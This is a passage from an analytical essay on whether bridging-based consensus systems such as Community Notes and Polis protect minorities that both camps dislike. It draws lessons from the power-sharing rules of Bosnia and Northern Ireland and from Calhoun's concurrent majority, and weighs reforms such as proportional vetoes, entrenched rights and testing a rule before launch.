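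X's public data could help distinguish these explanations because they include the time of each rating and an anonymous identifier for each rater. If the dislike is shared, support should come from established raters at both ends of the axis who otherwise seldom rate the same notes. If raters coordinated, clusters of accounts should have rated the same notes within a short time. The ratings cannot show which groups are missing, so a researcher would have to survey contributors about their caste and compare the answers with the caste makeup of the population. The reports on the caste notes include neither kind of evidence, so they give no firm basis for choosing between the explanations.

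Who could fix the problem depends on its cause. If Dalit contributors are absent, having more of them would help. If most people on both sides share a dislike, it would take many more Dalit contributors to overcome it. If the cause is coordination, X could tighten its existing checks for groups that rate together.

The government's own solution is a set of draft rules, published on 30 March, that would let it order the removal of notes about news and politics (The Wire, 2026). The Wire also reports that the government had already flagged to X several notes on BJP leaders' posts. Officials could use the new power to remove a slur against Dalits, but they could equally remove a correction of a minister's false claim about Muslims. The leaders whose posts attracted the notes would have a say in how officials used it.

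### Bosnia's three peoples

Some political systems required opposing groups to agree long before Community Notes did. Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution, which comes from the Dayton peace agreement that ended the war of 1992–95, names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples". Each people has one seat in the three-member presidency and five in the House of Peoples, the upper house of parliament. If a majority of one people's delegates declare that a proposal threatens that people's vital interests, the proposal needs a majority of each people's delegates to pass.

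The constitution calls everyone else "Others". They can vote and sit in the lower house, but they can't stand for the presidency or sit in the House of Peoples. In the 2013 census, almost 4% of the population did not identify with any of the three peoples.

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged this at the European Court of Human Rights. Both were prominent public figures, and the election commission had confirmed in writing that Finci could not run because of his Jewish origin. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the court ruled that both exclusions were discriminatory.

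The judges' account suggests that the exclusion came about through omission more than hostility. The negotiators at Dayton needed the consent of three warring peoples. The court accepted that this could explain why other communities had no seat at the talks, without necessarily justifying the result. The negotiators could leave out Jews and Roma without disliking them, because neither group had an army or could prevent a settlement.

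Later rulings found that the three-category system also excluded other people. In *Zornić* (2014), the court ruled for a woman who refused to declare an ethnic affiliation and wanted to stand as a citizen. In *Pilav* (2016), it ruled for a Bosniak who could not stand for the presidency because he lived in Republika Srpska, the part of the country that elects the Serb member. The court's Grand Chamber rejected a further case, *Kovačević*, as inadmissible in 2025, but that did not overturn the earlier judgments.

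Bosnia still had not changed the rules when it held its 2022 general election, 13 years after the first ruling. An amendment needs two-thirds of those voting in the lower house and must also pass the House of Peoples, where the three peoples hold every seat. Their parties have disagreed about what should replace the current system. Some Croat politicians, for example, wanted to tie reform to a change in how voters choose the Croat member of the presidency, because Bosniak votes can decide that contest. Until the parties agree on a reform, the 1995 constitution stays in force. The exclusion began as an omission, but it has lasted because of this deadlock, even though it is now well known.

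### Northern Ireland's "Others"

Northern Ireland's power-sharing system dates from the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. Members of its Assembly register as Unionist, Nationalist or Other. Ordinary business needs a simple majority, but certain important decisions need cross-community support. By signing a petition of concern, 30 members can extend that requirement to many other decisions.

The Northern Ireland Act 1998 sets out two ways to show cross-community support. Under "parallel consent", a measure needs more than half of all members voting, more than half of the unionists and more than half of the nationalists. Under a "weighted majority", it needs at least 60% of all members voting and at least 40% of each bloc. Votes from members designated "Other" count towards the overall total, but neither test requires a minimum share of them.

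After the 2022 election the Assembly had 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 Others. If all 90 vote, a measure needs votes from at least 15 unionists even by the easier route, so 23 unionists can block a measure that everyone else supports. Others would need 45 members to block one on their own. Their votes still have some effect, because if all 18 oppose a measure, the two blocs must find 46 supporters among their own 72 members.

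A member's label as unionist or nationalist can change the outcome of a vote. On 2 November 2001, the Northern Ireland Assembly voted 72 to 30 in favour of electing David Trimble and Mark Durkan as First Minister and deputy First Minister. Every nationalist who voted supported them, but unionists voted 30 to 29 against. The election failed because it then required parallel consent, which meant a majority of both unionists and nationalists.

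Four days later, three members of the Alliance Party, which registers as Other, had temporarily re-registered as unionists. Trimble and Durkan then won with 31 of the 60 unionist votes. The three members' opinion of the candidates had not changed, but their support counted toward the unionist requirement only after they re-registered.

In 2001, the default was to have no First Minister, which hurt both blocs and gave them a reason to find a way round the rule. The blocs have less reason to do this when the default mainly hurts people outside them. In November 2015, a motion calling for same-sex marriage won 53 votes, a narrow majority of those voting. It failed because the Democratic Unionist Party had signed a petition of concern and too few unionists supported the motion. Same-sex couples in Northern Ireland could not marry until the UK Parliament changed the law in 2019.

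The system disadvantages both Others and same-sex couples, but for different reasons. Others have a weaker vote because a settlement between two communities overlooked them. Same-sex marriage was defeated because the rule turned opposition within one community into a veto. Neither outcome required unionists and nationalists to unite against a third group.

### Calhoun's interests

Calhoun's concurrent majority never became law, so it can show how a designer chose the sides but not how the system would have performed. In writings published after his death in 1850, he proposed that the United States have two presidents, one from each section of the country, and that both would have to approve an act of Congress before it could become law.

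The two sections were the North and the slaveholding South. In the 1850 census, about 58% of the people in Calhoun's state, South Carolina, were enslaved. Their interest in freedom was as large as any interest in the state, but the scheme gave it no weight. A southern president could have blocked any federal law against slavery, which would have left slavery as it was.

Calhoun excluded enslaved people deliberately, whereas the negotiators at Dayton had simply been attending to other groups. In an 1837 Senate speech he had called slavery "a positive good". The rule was meant to stop a majority from oppressing another interest, but it protected a much worse oppression within that interest, which could continue without any agreement between North and South.

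### From elected blocs to rating algorithms

These institutions are evidence of what happens when a rule counts some divisions and leaves others out. People outside the counted division depend on the goodwill of the sides, and they can lose without anyone meaning to harm them. This follows from how the rules add up consent, so it should also apply to Community Notes. A Roma candidate in Bosnia and a member of a small sect on X face a similar difficulty, because the outcome depends on agreement between other people.

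The three cases are much weaker evidence about how often two hostile camps would agree on an attack, because no such agreement passed through the voting rules in any of them. Party leaders also behave differently from raters. They bargain for months, trade votes and answer to electorates, and they may stir up fear of the other side because their seats depend on it. A rater scores one note at a time, anonymously, and has little opportunity to make deals. Deliberate trades are therefore less likely on a platform, but there is also no leader to restrain the raters or speak for a group they have forgotten.

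The barriers also differ. Bosnia's constitution bars Finci from standing for office, whereas any user who meets the programme's conditions can rate notes, whatever their religion. FORUM-ASIA, a network of Asian human rights organisations, asks in its submission to the Oversight Board, *Call for Public Comments* (2025), whether fear of surveillance or reprisals could keep people out in practice.

An algorithm can redefine the opposing sides more easily than a constitution can. Bosnia wrote its three peoples into its constitution in 1995, while Community Notes recalculates the axis that divides its raters as new ratings arrive. If a neglected division came to explain more of the ratings, the axis could shift towards it. But an individual rater cannot switch sides as easily as the Alliance members, who did so within days by signing a form, because a rater's position depends on their whole rating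 history.

Bosnia's long deadlock is the least applicable part of the comparison. The excluded communities there have to wait for the three peoples to agree on a reform, but X and Meta can change a formula without their contributors' consent. If their rules keep overlooking a group after someone has pointed it out, the companies can't blame a disagreement between the camps.

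## Changes that would protect a group both sides dislike

Suppose 70 of the 100 people in each cluster support banning rallies by a group both clusters dislike. The ban passes a 60% threshold in both clusters and gets a Polis score of 0.48. Whoever runs the consultation could change the rule to stop it, but every change has a drawback, and some work only against other kinds of attack.

### Counting the target group as a cluster

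The most direct change is to treat the target group as a third cluster. Suppose 20 of its members join the 200 other participants and all vote against the ban. Their estimated agreement is (0 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 1/22, and multiplying the old score by this lowers it from 0.48 to 0.02. The ban also fails the 60% threshold, because nobody in the third cluster supports it. Under majority rule it would still pass, by 140 votes to 80.

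This works less well if members' votes are missing. Participants in Anthropic's consultation voted on about one statement in eight. At that rate, only two or three of the 20 members would vote on the ban, and two votes against it would lower its score to 0.12. A harmless statement with the same support in the two large clusters and two votes in favour from the third would still score much higher, at 0.36.

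Other small groups could fairly ask for the same treatment, and each cluster the organisers add lowers the scores. The table's last column uses the 0.723 cutoff from Anthropic's consultation, and both columns leave out the added 1 and 2.

| Clusters | Score with 80% support in each | Support needed in each to score 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 97% |

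Part of this fall is arithmetic, because the statement is equally popular in every cluster, however many there are. Organisers could allow for that by lowering the cutoff. But agreement among all the clusters also becomes rarer as their number grows. If each cluster had a 90% chance of accepting a sensible proposal, independently of the others, two clusters would both accept it 81% of the time, while ten would all accept it only 35% of the time.

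Small clusters also gain vetoes over matters that have little to do with their rights, such as parking bays. Organisers can avoid most of these vetoes by counting the group separately only when a proposal would take something away from it.

### A veto in proportion to size

In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a more limited veto that lets a group block a share of the options equal to its share of the voters. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, adapt this idea to deciding which options a society should accept at all. A group can block an option if every member disapproves of it and ranks it low enough. For 20 people out of 220 ranking 200 statements, "low enough" means among the bottom 18. Nobody has to sort voters into clusters beforehand, because any set of people who object together can use the veto.

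A stronger version compares the number of objectors with the number of people who support the option, instead of with all voters. The ban has 140 supporters, so the 20 members could block it if they all ranked it among their bottom 28 statements. This version also rejects anything most voters disapprove of. Dong and colleagues tested several rules on 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical prompt and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 cases, majority approval accepted at least one answer that a minority was large enough to block under Moulin's principle. The stronger version rejects all such answers by design.

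A proportional veto does not protect a small group in a simple referendum. If the only options are to ban the rallies or allow them, a group needs more than half the voters to block either one. With four options, it needs more than a quarter. A long list of statements gives small groups more power, but a group with 1% of the voters could still block only one statement out of 200. If its opponents submitted five versions of the ban, they could expect four to remain. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with ranked lists, where a group may be able to keep any one option it opposes away from the top, but not several at once.

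Polis would also need a different ballot to use a veto based on rankings, since its users don't rank statements. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) offers a version of the veto for votes that only approve or disapprove. To get a veto, a group must be large enough, and its members must accept enough of the other options. The second condition would deny a veto to people who object to nearly everything.

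### Rights that no vote can remove

Constitutions usually protect minorities differently, by putting some rights out of a majority's reach. If a consultation's rules barred statements that would take away a group's freedom to assemble, the ban would never go to a vote and its 0.48 would not matter.

The best-known American argument for this kind of protection comes from a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Carolene Products*. Courts normally leave laws to elected legislatures, partly because a group that loses one vote can find allies and win the next. The court suggested, in a sentence reproduced in the National Constitution Center's *United States v. Carolene Products Co*, that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" may stop this process from working, so judges should examine laws affecting those minorities more closely. A group that both sides dislike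 is in that position because neither side wants it as an ally.

Law & Liberty's *About Those Strange Citations at the End of Footnote 4* points out that the footnote was a side remark and that the court expressly declined to decide the question. The footnote still became very influential. According to *Polarization, Victimization, and Judicial Review*, lawyers once thought the reasoning behind it was a good explanation of why judicial review exists.

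Ackerman (1985), in *Beyond Carolene Products*, objected that the footnote picks out the wrong groups. Members of a discrete and insular minority are easy to identify and mostly deal with one another, so they can organise, raise money and bargain. Groups whose members are anonymous or dispersed have more trouble doing so. Ackerman's examples included gay people, who could often hide that they were gay, and the victims of poverty, who are both anonymous and dispersed.

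The objection has some force against bridging. A close-knit minority whose members vote alike is the most likely to form its own cluster. Atheists, who rarely organise and differ about most other things, would probably never form one. If the organisers listed protected minorities with the footnote in mind, they might protect the groups that least need protection.

Protecting rights instead of listed groups largely avoids this problem. An atheist who belongs to no organisation has the same right to hold a meeting as a member of a close-knit religious community. But somebody still has to choose the rights and enforce them. Congress passed the Communist Control Act even though the First Amendment protected speech and assembly. Many harms, such as a true but embarrassing note under a sect's posts, also fall outside any list of rights.

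### A higher bar for taking rights away

Organisers could require 60% support in every cluster for a restrictive proposal but only a simple majority of all participants for a protective one. This alone would not stop the shared-target ban, which already has 70% support in each cluster. The bar for restrictive proposals would have to rise above 70%, and a ban with 80% support on each side could still pass. No general principle sets the right level. Dong and colleagues think it depends on the application, and that 90% may suit some decisions and 40% others.

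The change helps more with proposals that the group needs. The protection that only one side wants, with 57.5% support overall, would now pass. So would the repeal of a wartime ban that only one cluster still wants, which means a ban would be fairly easy to lift even though it would be hard to pass.

Someone must first decide which proposals are restrictive, and that decision can determine the outcome. A ban on racist speech protects one group and restricts another. Upper-caste protesters in India saw rules against caste discrimination as an attack on themselves. A proposal could reasonably be defined as restrictive if it takes from a particular group something that other people keep. Some cases would still be disputed, but the definition would at least cover a ban on one group's rallies.

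X could use the same idea by setting a higher publication threshold for notes that disparage a group. A threshold of 0.50 would have hidden the hostile note about the sect, because the note's intercept was 0.48. But X would need people or a language model to decide which notes disparage a group, and camps would dispute those decisions too.

### One named group at a time

A statement that bans two groups, each disliked by a different side, can pass even though each ban would fail alone. If the organisers allow only one target per statement, the package becomes two separate bans and both fail. This restores the protection that scattered dislikes gave the two groups. The rule doesn't protect a group both sides dislike, because a ban on that group already names only one target.

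The rule also has to deal with vague targets such as "extremist groups". The organisers would have to ask the proposer which group is meant. They should require a single named target only where a proposal singles people out, and allow general rules about conduct, such as a limit on noise at rallies. General rules are safer for minorities because the majority must live under them as well.

Organisers can't split a package on Polis by editing the statement. They have to reject it and submit replacements, which start without votes (Gelauff, 2026). *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff's paper, examines 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants. Of the 115 with a known policy, only 59 required approval before a statement appeared. In the others, participants could start voting on a package before any moderator had read it.

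### Representation instead of consensus

Another approach aims to represent each sizeable body of opinion rather than find agreement. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) defines the basic requirement. If *n* people choose *k* items, then in any group of at least *n/k* people who all approve the same item, at least one person must approve something on the final list.

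Suppose the 220 participants have to produce a list of 11 statements, so a group of 20 is large enough to deserve one. All 20 members of the target group agree that "the group should be free to hold rallies like anyone else", and hardly anyone else does. A list of the 11 most popular statements might contain nothing that any of the 20 supports. Justified representation forbids such a list. Adding the statement about rallies would satisfy the requirement, but so would adding any statement that even one of the 20 supports, such as one about parking bays.

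Choosing comments by popularity can leave out even large groups. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 51% of participants who agree with one set of comments and 49% who agree with another. A list of the most popular comments then shows only the first set. In the paper's test on combined votes from a liberal and a conservative Reddit forum, about a quarter of voters approved of at most one of the ten most popular comments. A proportional method with access to the same votes reduced that share to less than a tenth.

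Bridging can also miss a small group because someone has to recognise the group first. In the comparison by Hafid and colleagues, the bridging method required data on participants' political leanings, whereas the proportional methods used only their votes. The proportional methods could therefore still give a place to a group that nobody had labelled, provided it was large enough. For a list of five statements, the group would need a fifth of the participants.

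But including a statement that supports the group does not remove the ban from the list. Justified representation depends only on what people approve, not what they oppose. The ban's 140 supporters are entitled to representation too, so the list could contain both "the group should be free to hold rallies" and "ban the group's rallies". That list might accurately reflect public opinion, but if it becomes a set of rules, the group may still lose the right to hold rallies.

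*Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that separates a minority's claim to be spared candidates it opposes from its claim to elect candidates it likes. A hundred voters choose ten candidates. Sixty voters like every candidate in two sets, one of seven and one of ten. The other 40 oppose the set of seven, have no opinion about the set of ten, and like a third set, also of ten, about which the 60 have no opinion. Counting approvals alone can elect all seven candidates whom the 40 oppose. Subtracting disapprovals elects the ten candidates whom the 60 like and the 40 have no opinion about, so the 40 avoid the candidates they oppose but get none they like.

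Their share would be four seats. Kraiczy and colleagues ask whether blocking the seven should count towards that share, and work out both answers. In one model, keeping out a disliked candidate counts as much as electing a favourite, so the 40 may get fewer than four seats. In the other, they keep their full share, and a candidate who faces opposition needs more support to be elected. The second model suits a target group better, because it would be odd for people to lose part of their representation by keeping their right to assemble.

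### Finding a small group when most votes are missing

Organisers can count the target group as a cluster only if they know who belongs to it. Polis is unlikely to find a small group by itself. Gelauff found that 85 of 114 conversations ended with only two clusters. When Gelauff recalculated the clusters from the final votes, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, and in 33 of those it went up. The numbers differ because Polis starts each update from the previous clusters, so the order in which people vote can affect the result. The recalculated number isn't necessarily better, but a minority's veto shouldn't depend on the order of voting.

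Missing votes make the problem worse. Halpern and colleagues report that participants in Taiwan's consultation on ride-hailing voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 comments, or about 5%. If the software had chosen those comments at random, the number that any two participants had both voted on would have averaged about half a comment. Twenty members of a minority could therefore agree on everything while their votes showed almost no evidence of it.

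Because Polis fills gaps with the average vote, a member of the target group who never saw the ban appears on the map as a mild supporter of it. Better predictions may not solve this. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, tested methods for predicting missing votes on 14 consultations and found that accurate methods could still misrepresent groups. Even the best method misjudged support in the worst-affected group by an average of about 22 percentage points, enough to turn 45% support into 67%. They left out demographic groups with fewer than 25 members, so a group of 20 might fare worse.

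Collecting more votes on fewer statements is more promising. In some of the conversations Gelauff studied, organisers accepted few new statements, and the typical participant voted on 93% of the statements available. In conversations with a long and growing list, the figure was 15%. At 93%, about 19 of the 20 members would vote on the ban. Halpern and colleagues propose using earlier votes to choose which comments to show each new participant. Organisers could similarly show everyone any statement that names a group.

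They could also ask people whether they belong to the group. Polis allows statements about the participants themselves, such as "I currently own a cat", and shows them early. But members of a hated group may not want to identify themselves, and opponents can lie. If 30 people who support the ban pretended to be members, support in the group's cluster would rise from zero to 60% and the ban would pass. Recruiting members independently through the group's own organisations would make this harder, but it would favour well-organised minorities, which worried Ackerman least.

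### Neo-Nazis and religious minorities

If participants decide which groups get a veto, those who dislike a group will vote to leave it out. If the organisers decide, the group's protection depends on their sympathies. Alternatively, any group that a proposal singles out could count as a cluster for that vote. Nobody would then have to judge which groups deserve protection, but neo-Nazis could veto a ban on neo-Nazi rallies.

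A tolerance theorist would accept this, at least for basic liberties, because rights reserved for minorities people sympathize with would not count as tolerance in the political scientists' sense. An exception for dangerous groups would also work badly in practice, because frightened people are poor judges of who is dangerous. In 1954 Congress thought of Communists much as many people now think of neo-Nazis, so such an exception would have failed the people who most needed protection at the time.

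The opposing answer is that neo-Nazis want to take away other people's rights, and a religious minority usually doesn't. A neo-Nazi march past a synagogue may keep worshippers at home, so giving both groups the same freedom can leave one of them less free. Germany's constitution partly reflects this argument by letting the Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to destroy the democratic order. Defenders of this exception can cite the court's ban of a neo-Nazi party in 1952, and tolerance theorists can reply that the court used the same power to ban the Communist Party in 1956.

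The tolerance theorist seems to have the better argument about rights. Neo-Nazis should be able to rally on the same terms as anyone else and should lose that freedom for threats or violence. A court can judge from evidence whether either occurred, while a poll of people who detest them is a poor way to establish it. But a group can have equal rights without having the same veto as other groups. If 20 neo-Nazis counted as a cluster in every vote, they could cut the score of a proposal to protect a mosque to 1/22 of what it would otherwise be. This is a strong reason to confine a target group's veto to proposals that would restrict that group, and to rely on fixed rights where possible, since these give nobody power over other people's proposals.

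### A test to run before launch

Organisers can check what a rule does to unpopular groups before anyone's rights depend on it. They would pick several named groups, some that both sides dislike and some that only one side dislikes, and write hostile and protective statements about each in similar words. A paid panel would vote on all of them, and the organisers would count the same votes under majority rule and under the bridging rule. Suppose there are 40 statements of each kind and the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

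| Statements accepted, out of 40 | Majority rule | Bridging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, disliked by one side | 14 | 1 |
| Protective, disliked by one side | 18 | 5 |
| Hostile, disliked by both sides | 9 | 8 |
| Protective, disliked by both sides | 4 | 3 |

Here bridging stops 13 attacks on groups that one side dislikes, but it also stops 13 protections for them. Whether that is a good trade depends on which rights these groups already have. For groups that both sides dislike, bridging makes almost no difference. A total for all groups would hide this, because hostile statements fall from 23 to 9 overall. The organisers should then add a safeguard, such as a fixed list of rights, and count the votes again.

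Polis has no pass mark, so its organisers would compare the 20 statements with the highest scores with the 20 most popular ones. They could also use Dong and colleagues' measure of how much of its proportional veto a group would need to block a statement. If all 20 members of the target group rank the ban last among 200 statements, they need only about a twentieth of their veto to block it, so a bridging rule that accepts the ban is overriding a very strong objection.

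X and Meta could begin by examining the notes they already have. Outside researchers could take X's public data, label notes about particular minorities as hostile or protective, and compare the published ones with those that a simple majority of raters found helpful.

Even if none of 30 hostile statements passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as about 10%. Opinion also changes, as Mutz found, so organisers would need to repeat the test periodically, especially after a terrorist attack or the start of a war, when both sides may turn on the same group.
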